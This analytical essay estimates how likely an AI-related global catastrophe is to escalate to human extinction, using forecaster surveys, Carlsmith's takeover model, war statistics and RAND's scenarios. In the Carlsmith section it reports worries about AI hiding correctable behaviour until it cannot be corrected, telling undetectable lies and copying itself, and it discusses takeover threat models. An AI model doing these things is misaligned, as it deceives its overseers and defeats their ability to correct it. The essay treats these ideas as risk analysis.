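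The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid. Multiplying that by an escalation probability of 18% gives a 1.8% chance of extinction, while using 2% gives 0.2%. Both results are probably too high for cooperative AI, because the 10% also includes takeover.

The ratio also depended on the date. For superforecasters it was 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, and for AI experts it was 6%, 22% and 25%. Perhaps forecasters expected later AI to be more dangerous. The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers had lower ratios for 2100, 5% among superforecasters and 8% among AI experts, though only five experts were in this group.

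These figures are all ratios of group medians, so they may not match any forecaster's own view. Suppose three people put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.1%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, a ratio of 5%. But the three people's own ratios are 90%, 0.5% and 1%, with a median of only 1%. A better method is to calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked what share of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. In the rapid scenario, the median share was 67%, the same as the ratio of the two medians, so the two methods sometimes agree.

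LEAP allows a similar estimate one level down, from a major harm event to a global catastrophe. For 2050, the median expert forecast for a catastrophe is 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, and the forecast for a harm event is 62%. Dividing the catastrophe forecasts by 62% gives ratios of about 2% and 8%. These ratios mix scenarios, because the harm event forecast isn't split into slow and rapid progress. If rapid progress makes the harm event more likely than 62%, the upper ratio should be lower. Like the XPT's ratios for AI, these include takeover. They are low partly because a major harm event is a mild starting point.

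### Carlsmith's 40% step

An older estimate starts from much greater damage. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. It considers AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do.

| Step | Probability |
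|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power against their makers' intentions and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
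| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six steps' probabilities gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, and reported that using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%. A footnote excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so the total does not measure the risk from cooperative AI. The fifth step is still a useful comparison because it covers the move from serious harm to permanent loss.

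The 40% is more plausible than it first looks because, by the fifth step, the damage has come from AI seeking power, in a world where safe AI is much harder to make than unsafe AI. The same failure can then happen again with a more capable system. The size of the damage alone would make 40% look far too high, since a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

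Several of his reasons for worry depend on AI having goals of its own. Training that punishes an AI for lying may teach it to tell only the lies nobody will catch. A capable system can work out which behaviour people would correct and hold it back until they can no longer correct it, so the warning signs may stop while the problem remains. It might copy itself onto an unknown number of computers, and it might survive a biological attack that would also kill a human attacker. Safety methods may also make AI less useful, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. If all capable AI reliably obeys, most of these reasons disappear.

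The reasons that have to do with people still apply when AI is obedient. Fast progress leaves little time to learn from accidents, competition rewards those who take risks, and some people are much less careful than others. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem. People could be just as slow to deal with a danger from obedient AI, even if everyone understood it.

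A user could give an obedient AI some of the advantages of a hostile one. A terrorist, for example, could order it to hide, copy itself and keep working after the terrorist's arrest. But the AI would still be carrying out a person's plan, and most people who want power also want a world to enjoy it in. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate for cooperative AI, and probably too high for the route through mass death.

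### Correction after early failures

Carlsmith expected people to contain many early failures. High-profile nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and countries have largely avoided human cloning. A frightening AI failure might similarly lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems.

Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed the report in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted its 65% probability of a trillion dollars in damage but halved the probability of the next step, from 40% to 20%. He argued that society already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that they keep one another in check. If an AI began to do great damage, people could use other AI against it, block shipments of computer chips or bomb its data centres. He also thought that society is, if anything, too cautious about new technology. No country ran trials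 in 2020 that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to Covid-19, although he thought such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more.

Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents protects people only if people are among the competitors. Competition among humans, for example, has not given chimpanzees any power. This is a strong reply about disobedient AI but a weak one about cooperative AI, because the competitors are then people using AI that does what they want. Aschenbrenner's main examples of agents in check were China and Amazon, and the question about cooperative AI concerns users such as states and companies.

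No state or company has yet had capable AI that reliably obeys, so their history does not settle the question. Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave the same step probabilities from below 1% to 95%, so experience with human rivals did not persuade all of them.

Correction also requires a failure that people survive and learn from. Carlsmith thought there might be only a narrow range of AI dangerous enough to frighten governments into a worldwide pause but too weak to take over. The range seems wider for misuse, because an AI-assisted attack would be a warning whether it killed ten people or ten million. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that warnings from misuse might even lead people to correct misaligned AI.

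But people could draw the wrong lesson. After a cyberattack, they might improve computer security but do nothing about pathogens. If the AI worked as intended, they might also blame the attacker and leave the technology unchanged, as people often blame the driver and not the car.

Governments may act before a disaster. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models had already been released, so the order did not count as a restriction on first release, but it shows that a government can act quickly against a product in use. In the equation, such a response mostly lowers the probability of catastrophe.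 It raises Q only if it also helps survivors recover.

### How a chain of steps can mislead

The most common complaint about estimates like Carlsmith's is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination as an example. Silver divided the campaign into six stages. By his reasoning, Trump would have had only a 25% chance of winning even after passing the first four. But a candidate who had defied expectations four times would probably be stronger than Silver had thought, so the last two stages should have looked easier.

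Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people know they should assume the earlier stages have happened, but find it hard to change their beliefs enough when they are only imagining them. Anyone estimating Q can make this mistake. To avoid it, they need to picture a world where a tenth of humanity has just died, which may well have hostile governments, poor public health or unusually capable attackers.

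Shared causes like these can change the answer a lot. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile, with a 9% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent. The other half are robust, with chances of 1% and 2%. The averages are 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%. But most catastrophes happen in the fragile worlds, where recovery is also less likely, so the correct figure is about 0.8%. The equation still works if Q is the chance of permanence in the worlds where a catastrophe happens, rather than the average across all worlds.

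The number of steps matters too, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied the probabilities of seven steps. To check whether the method was a trick, the paper applied the same steps to 2100 and got about 41%, so a long chain can produce a moderate number. But small changes at each step compound. Seven steps of 52% each multiply to about 1%, and seven of 88% to about 41%. Someone who sets every step slightly too low will get a total that is much too low.

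In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". Carlsmith accepted that his chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe, and would have added a percentage point or two for them. To test whether the number of steps affected the result, he also wrote a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. It also came to about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

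He also had a good reason for breaking the problem up, which is that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter noted that good forecasters often split questions this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. When two countries quarrel, for example, people jump straight to the probability of war. Going through the steps in between usually lowers the estimate.

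A vivid story can also push an estimate up. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* asked which was more likely: that Kamala Harris would become the next president, or that Joe Biden would be removed from office and Harris would become president. The second cannot be more likely, because it is only one way for the first to happen. Similarly, a story of extinction in which a cult uses AI to design a virus, evades the police and infects every country may be easier to believe than the bare claim that AI misuse will cause extinction, but it must be less probable because it adds conditions.

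*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many routes to disaster can inflate the estimate of total risk. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one disaster. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. The list may also count the same danger twice, for example if both "war" and "engineered pandemic" include a war fought with pathogens.

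Very small probability estimates need a further correction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a chain of steps gives a 0.001% risk of extinction, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, about fifty times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The paper's test case is the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Forecasts of human extinction rest on far less settled science, so an estimate of one in a million deserves little trust unless the argument for it is exceptionally strong.

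### What changes if all capable AI is cooperative

Subtracting takeover from an existing forecast leaves the other risks unchanged, but they would probably change because the question also assumes that AI is very capable. After the XPT, its organisers asked forecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Part of the rise may come from wording, since the later question was not limited to extinction caused by AI.

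AI that reliably does what people ask may also spread unusually fast. Carlsmith observed that if nobody could build a reliable aeroplane, there would be few flights, not constant crashes. By the same reasoning, armies, laboratories and power companies should adopt reliably obedient AI sooner, and more people would have access to it, including some who want to do harm. There would also be fewer small accidents to make governments cautious.

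Suppose that people's use of AI has a 6% chance of causing a global catastrophe if AI spreads fast and a 2% chance if it spreads slowly. If the two speeds are equally likely, the overall chance is 4%. If learning that AI is cooperative raises the probability of fast spread to 75%, the overall chance rises to 5%. But AI might be cooperative because developers were slow and careful. If learning that it is cooperative instead lowers the probability of fast spread to 25%, the overall chance falls to 3%.

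Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why AI turned out to be cooperative. If all capable AI obeys because obedience is easy to achieve, reckless companies, dictators and criminals can have obedient AI too, and the probability of catastrophe goes up. If it obeys because a few careful developers keep everyone else from building capable AI, it would be harder for a terrorist to get such a system, but very few people would hold great power, which raises the probability of a permanent loss of control without mass death.

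## What past disasters can tell us

The escalation probabilities so far rest on forecasters' judgement. A count of real disasters would be better evidence if there had been enough very large ones. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) estimates that the Second World War killed about 73 million people, or 3% of everyone alive. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, in the second and third centuries, killed up to 19%, but over several decades, which is too slow to count as a global catastrophe. Hardly any past disaster counts as one, so nobody can estimate the escalation probability by counting how many escalated. The alternative is to find a pattern in the sizes of smaller disasters and extend it to larger ones.

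### Why war deaths have a heavy tail

The sizes of wars vary far more than the heights of adults, which cluster around an average. Clauset (2019) illustrates this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* by imagining that Americans' heights kept their real average of 1.7 metres but followed the kind of distribution that fits wars. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Such a distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve implies. After measuring a thousand of these people, we would still know little about the average, because a single giant among the rest could change it.

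Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, found this pattern in the wars of 1820 to 1945. He argued that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the record fits them, at least for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. In a power law, every tenfold increase in size divides the probability by the same factor. A number called the tail exponent, written *a*, sets that factor:

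P(at least y deaths | at least x deaths) = (x/y)^a

A war ten times as large is about a third as likely if *a* is 0.5, and a tenth as likely if *a* is 1. A war that has killed one million people would have to grow 8,000-fold to kill eight billion, roughly the whole of humanity. The probability of that is about 1% if *a* is 0.5 and about 0.01% if *a* is 1.

Published estimates for wars are closer to the first value. *How bad could a war get?*, by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, reviews seven works that fit power laws to battle deaths. The estimated tail exponents range from 0.35 to 0.74.

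| Tail exponent | Where it comes from | P(8 billion deaths, given 1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Lowest in Clare and Martin's review | 4.3% |
| 0.53 | Clauset | 0.9% |
| 0.60 | Average in Clare and Martin's review | 0.5% |
| 0.67 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.25% |
| 0.74 | Highest in Clare and Martin's review | 0.13% |
| 1 | Illustration | 0.01% |

(Clauset's paper gives 1.53, because it describes the probability of a war of one exact size, which falls off faster by one power. Cirillo and Taleb give the reciprocal of the tail exponent, about 1.5.)

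The same formula gives a much higher chance of extinction once a disaster has killed a tenth of humanity. The death toll would then have to grow only tenfold, and the chance of that would be 32% with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% with an exponent of 1. The superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons was 1.9%, so they evidently thought the last tenfold increase was much less likely than a power law implies, and there are good reasons to agree with them.

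### The ceiling at eight billion

A power law has no upper limit. In a discussion of his *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco Grilo points out that such a law makes going from 800 million deaths to 8 billion exactly as likely as going from 8 billion to 80 billion. The second is impossible, so the formula must fail somewhere before the death toll reaches the world population, which is the toll at which humanity would be extinct.

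Cirillo and Taleb ran into this problem with 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. Their tail exponent is below 1, and a power law that heavy has an infinite average. To avoid this, they converted each death toll Y, scaled to today's population, into a new number Z:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

H is the world population and L is the smallest death toll they included. For ordinary wars Z is almost the same as Y, but as Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. They fitted a power law to Z and converted the result back into deaths. For wars with more than 145,000 deaths, this gave an average of about 37 million deaths, twice the average of the wars on record. The fitted average is higher because the curve allows for huge wars that have not happened.

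For wars that kill nearly everyone, the choice of formula matters more than the data. On Cirillo and Taleb's curve, a war that kills 10% of humanity has about a 9% chance of killing 99%. On an ordinary power law with the same exponent, the chance is 24%. Their curve also gives zero probability to a war that kills everyone, because Z would have to be infinite. That zero follows from the mathematics they chose, and they do not treat it as reassurance. They warn that people now have the technology and worldwide connections to kill everyone, whereas a Roman war could not have affected Australia.

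The data are also weak well below the ceiling. Estimates of the deaths in China's eighth-century An Lushan rebellion range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb found that errors like this barely change their exponent, but they still had few large wars to study. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with very irregular gaps. For the same reason, the lack of a world war since 1945 is weak evidence that the world has become safer. Clauset calculated that the relative peace would have to last about another century before it was clearly more than luck. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

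### Grilo's case for a tiny risk

Grilo thinks the record of war points to an almost zero risk of extinction. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, he used the number of combatants who died each year from 1816 to 2014, as a share of the world population. In the worst year the share was 0.15%, which he doubled to allow for civilians. He then fitted 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of the years and took the median prediction of the best 100. This gave an annual extinction probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16 trillion.

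A power law fitted to the same years gives 0.0122% a year, about two billion times as much. That is almost the same as an earlier estimate by Clare, who put the risk of an extinction-level war at about 1% by the end of the century. Grilo prefers the lower figure because very high annual death tolls seem to become rarer faster than a power law predicts, as they eventually must because deaths can't exceed the world's population. He found a similarly tiny risk for terrorism.

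Grilo's method has trouble choosing between curves. Those that fitted about equally well by his measure gave annual risks from zero to 15.7%. The top of that range is absurd, because humanity would almost certainly not have survived the past two centuries at that rate. But ruling it out does not show that the right answer is one in trillions. Clauset, who commented on a draft, said such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". He objected that Grilo's measure of fit is unsuitable for heavy tails, and that the largest events are so few that chance can make a tail look steeper than it is.

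In a follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, Grilo (2024) studied conflicts from 1400 to 2000. He fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. With nearly half of all the years included, the estimated annual risk was again about 0.012%. With only the worst 32, it was about 9 × 10⁻¹², more than ten million times lower. Grilo considers 32 data points enough, but many are years of the same war, so they are not independent and represent far fewer than 32 separate conflicts. Which years rank as the worst also depends on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the correction and called it "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Applying it moves the worst years from the two world wars to the early seventeenth century.

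Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high, but thought Grilo had overcorrected. In the discussion of Grilo's post, he argued that the Second World War was so large partly because of machine guns, bombs and a more connected world. Such changes shift the whole distribution of possible wars, so a sample in which a third of the wars predate 1900 will understate what a modern war could do. He also found it hard to believe that a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and active research on biological weapons faces an extinction-level war only once in 15 trillion years.

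Grilo answered that weapons had improved throughout the past six centuries without a clear rise in the share of humanity that died in conflict. The area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962, and ways of preventing damage tend to improve along with ways of causing it. He calls his figure a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about particular weapons, though he thinks only extraordinary evidence could raise it to a worrying level. He also said that such a low figure would make no sense for AI, which he would assess separately from war.

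Grilo's argument is convincing about wars fought with the weapons of the past. Even the worst of them killed only a small share of humanity, and nothing in the record suggests that a slightly larger war would have killed everyone. The argument is much less convincing about a war fought with weapons that capable AI helped to design, because those weapons are the reason to expect a different distribution of deaths. Even a 1% chance that the power law is right would also raise the annual risk to at least one in a million, nearly 20 million times his estimate.

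The answer also changes if an AI-assisted attack looks more like an epidemic than a war. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, Grilo applied a similar method to disease and found that the tail did not fall fast enough to make extinction astronomically unlikely. A power law can still give low numbers for deliberate attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) assumes one biological attack a year and a tail exponent of 0.5, which makes the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people about 0.0014%. It also assumes that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction, which gives an annual risk of about 1.4 in a million. That tenth is a guess at the escalation probability, which the historical record was supposed to supply.

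Deaths caused by AI are no better as evidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that there are too few to show a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

### Humanity's long survival

Humanity's survival so far gives a much firmer limit on the risk from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Humans and their close relatives, the genus *Homo*, have existed for about two million years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 870,000 a year, it would be about 10%. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this record to put the natural risk below 1 in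 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

The limit does not apply to dangers people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same 10% standard, surviving them rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 2.8%. There is no comparable record for capable AI yet. The limit may be too low today even for natural disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not have, which could interact with an old threat. For example, a volcanic winter would now hit people who depend on long-distance trade for food.

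A long record of survival is harder to interpret because nobody can observe their own species' extinction. Suppose a thousand planets each face a 1% risk of extinction per century, and another thousand each face a 50% risk. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer planets still have inhabitants, but only about one of the dangerous ones does. Historians on all 905 planets see the same record of ten centuries without extinction. If people on Earth can treat themselves as a random pick from these survivors, their survival is strong evidence that they live on a safe planet. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is valid. If it isn't, the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only a species that survived could read it.

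Grilo does not think this affects his estimate much, because although people could not have seen a war that killed everyone, they could have seen one that killed a tenth or half of humanity, and they never have. This reply works well for dangers that come in many sizes. It works less well for something like a self-spreading pathogen, which might usually die out and very occasionally kill nearly everyone, with few outcomes in between to serve as a warning.

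### Can anyone justify a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on any published probability. They consider three ways to justify one. The first is to use past cases. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents among similar drivers (a "reference class"), but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. The second is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency and damage, but there is no such theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

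Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. The accuracy check on the XPT had the same limitation.

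Their objection to reference classes is strongest for AI takeover. They call superintelligence and the loss of control over it the central uncertainties, and past wars and accidents provide no evidence about either. If AI is cooperative, loss of control is no longer a concern, and the remaining risks include wars and attacks by people, which have at least some history. But that history covers neither the weapons that capable AI might make possible nor permanent disempowerment.

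Governments still have to make decisions about AI without reliable probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that if the probabilities are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that claim either. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting numbers on unique events is useful, including for policy. One benefit is that people can then check who has predicted AI progress well, though this does not answer the point about rare events.

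A decision may not need a precise number. One contributor to Gary Marcus's newsletter proposes starting with the threshold at which a decision would change. Suppose screening orders for synthetic DNA is worth its cost if it prevents an annual extinction risk of at least one in a million. Two people who put the preventable risk at 0.001% and 0.1% disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both should support screening. Someone who accepts Grilo's estimate without adjustment would need another reason to support it, such as preventing smaller attacks.

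In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately from probability. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The support for rolling a star is 1/6, since one side definitely has one. The plausibility is 4/6, since up to four sides could have one. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability is 1/3. Similarly, a 25% probability of catastrophe might come from an expert with strong evidence on both sides or from one who knows almost nothing. Reporting ignorance separately does not make the 25% more accurate, but it lets a minister see whether more research could change it.

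### Which past, and which average?

Estimates based on reference classes vary widely depending on the class chosen. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. The figures cover risk from AI in general, including AI takeover.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
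|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| The arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Freitas-Groff's overall average | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The reported geometric mean for harm from AI so far is 0.14%, but the highest estimate in that class is 0.104%. An average can't exceed its highest input, so one of these figures must be wrong. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough, and the mistake probably matters little compared with the other choices.

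The species class shows how much the estimate can depend on one of these choices. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the others had caused. Dividing the same 50% among all eight gives about 6%, and dividing it among some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

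The method of averaging changes the overall result by a factor of more than a hundred. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so the highest ones dominate. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which gives very low estimates much more influence. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. (Freitas-Groff averages odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the numbers are small.)

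The arithmetic mean is right if each estimate comes from a different theory and each theory is equally likely to be true. A person with a 50% chance of living in a world with a 10% risk faces a risk of at least 5%, however safe the other world is. The geometric mean makes more sense if the estimates are all rough measurements of the same risk, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It doesn't work if any estimate is zero, because the result is then zero whatever the others are. Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate, while Grilo used the median, partly because he did not want one high estimate to outweigh dozens of tiny ones. Bates also argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that a mean can mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because most plausible worlds may have a lower risk than the mean. That is true, but people choosing a policy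 do not know which world they are in, so they cannot ignore the dangerous ones.

Rules for combining experts' estimates can matter just as much. Lohn gives an example with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined support for catastrophe is 32%, because each expert adds some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If the remainder is evidence that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4%.

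An estimate for cooperative AI should leave out the species class, which treats AI as a rival with interests of its own. Product defects are also a poor match, since most are unrelated to the end of civilisation. The closest classes are other proposed causes of extinction, at 0.005% over fifty years, and threatening inventions, at 3.9%. Their arithmetic mean is about 2% and their geometric mean is about 0.15%.

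The 3.9% estimate deserves less weight than it seems to, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff's method starts with a count of half an extinction and half a survival, then adds the real cases. After ten threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/11, or 4.5%. After a hundred, it is 0.5%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many inventions someone decides to call threatening.

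## Whether AI-assisted weapons could kill everyone

No invention has caused human extinction, but capable AI might help people make weapons unlike any past invention. Arguments that existential catastrophe is likely often assume that such AI would give people the means to cause extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at the American research organisation RAND, examined whether AI could kill every human if it tried, but not whether it would try. Most of the physical obstacles to killing everyone are the same whether a machine or a person gives the order, so much of the report's answer also applies to AI that does what people ask.

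### RAND's three scenarios

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an attack might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate, and what obstacles it would face, counting it as successful only if it killed every human.

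| Scenario | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons to reach everyone |
| Engineered pandemic | Possible, but of unknown likelihood | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Hiding a vast industrial effort |

Even if someone launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the explosions would miss a great many people, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs did.

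The team took pathogens more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave far more than the few thousand survivors who Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that people could probably design a pathogen that would kill nearly everyone it infected. It could not determine whether an attacker could also reach communities that isolated themselves.

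The RAND team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a mass of them smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

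The comparison with plastic understates the difficulty, because the world makes several hundred million tonnes of plastic a year. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had detected an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas. Overheating the planet would take more than ten thousand times as much gas. A large state might manage that, but it would also destroy its own country.

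RAND also listed four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the aim of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

If AI is cooperative, a person has to supply the aim of killing everyone, but some of the other requirements become easier to meet. A government already controls its own missiles and factories, so its AI does not have to break into them. The last requirement is still hard, because people who want everyone dead, themselves included, would have to leave machines behind to kill any survivors. An obedient AI might keep following its last instructions, but it would need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once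 enough people had died. An AI can match the best human experts at intellectual work and still have no robots capable of running a power station.

### The reply from the Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI seeking control would likewise only have to show enough strength, perhaps with help from propaganda and hired humans. Afterwards it could wipe people out by any means and over any length of time.

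This is the reply's main argument, but it depends on AI taking control first, which the cooperative case rules out. If a human takes the AI's place, the argument still explains how someone might conquer the world easily, but not why everyone would then die. A ruler who governs through obedient AI might have little use for human workers, but would still need a reason to exterminate them. Such a conquest would mainly risk permanent disempowerment.

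Other parts of the reply apply just as well to people who use obedient AI. RAND gave no reason why a future attacker would use only the three technologies it studied. The Observatory also doubts that a biological attack would have to wait for capable robots, because an attacker could hire or trick people into doing the physical work. That seems right for the early stages of an attack but less convincing for the hunt for survivors, since people who can see everyone else dying have little reason to keep working for pay.

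In the discussion under the reply, one reader asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The answer was again about loss of control and included no new technology. But scientists had described a candidate, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, five months before RAND's report came out.

### Why billions of deaths might not mean extinction

To end the species, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Even the loose threshold of 5,000 survivors would require killing 99.99994% of humanity. The outcome would depend most on the people who are hardest to kill, who differ from the average person in where they live, what they eat and how often they meet strangers.

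A nuclear winter could kill billions of people without killing everyone. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food and would not switch to hardier crops or to foods such as seaweed, so good preparation could lower the toll.

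Others think the smoke would cool the climate less. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated an exchange of 100 small nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to cool the climate for long. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel on the ground. The dispute greatly affects the estimated number of deaths but has much less bearing on extinction, because even in the worst of these estimates more than two billion people would survive, and Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed their own populations.

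In a pandemic, distance protects people better than wealth does. American Samoa shut out ships from infected ports in 1918 and had no deaths from the influenza that killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa. If a hundred isolated communities each had an independent 90% chance of infection, the chance of all being infected would be only about 0.003%. But the chances would be far from independent if, say, every community relied on the same supply ships or an attacker sought out the remote ones.

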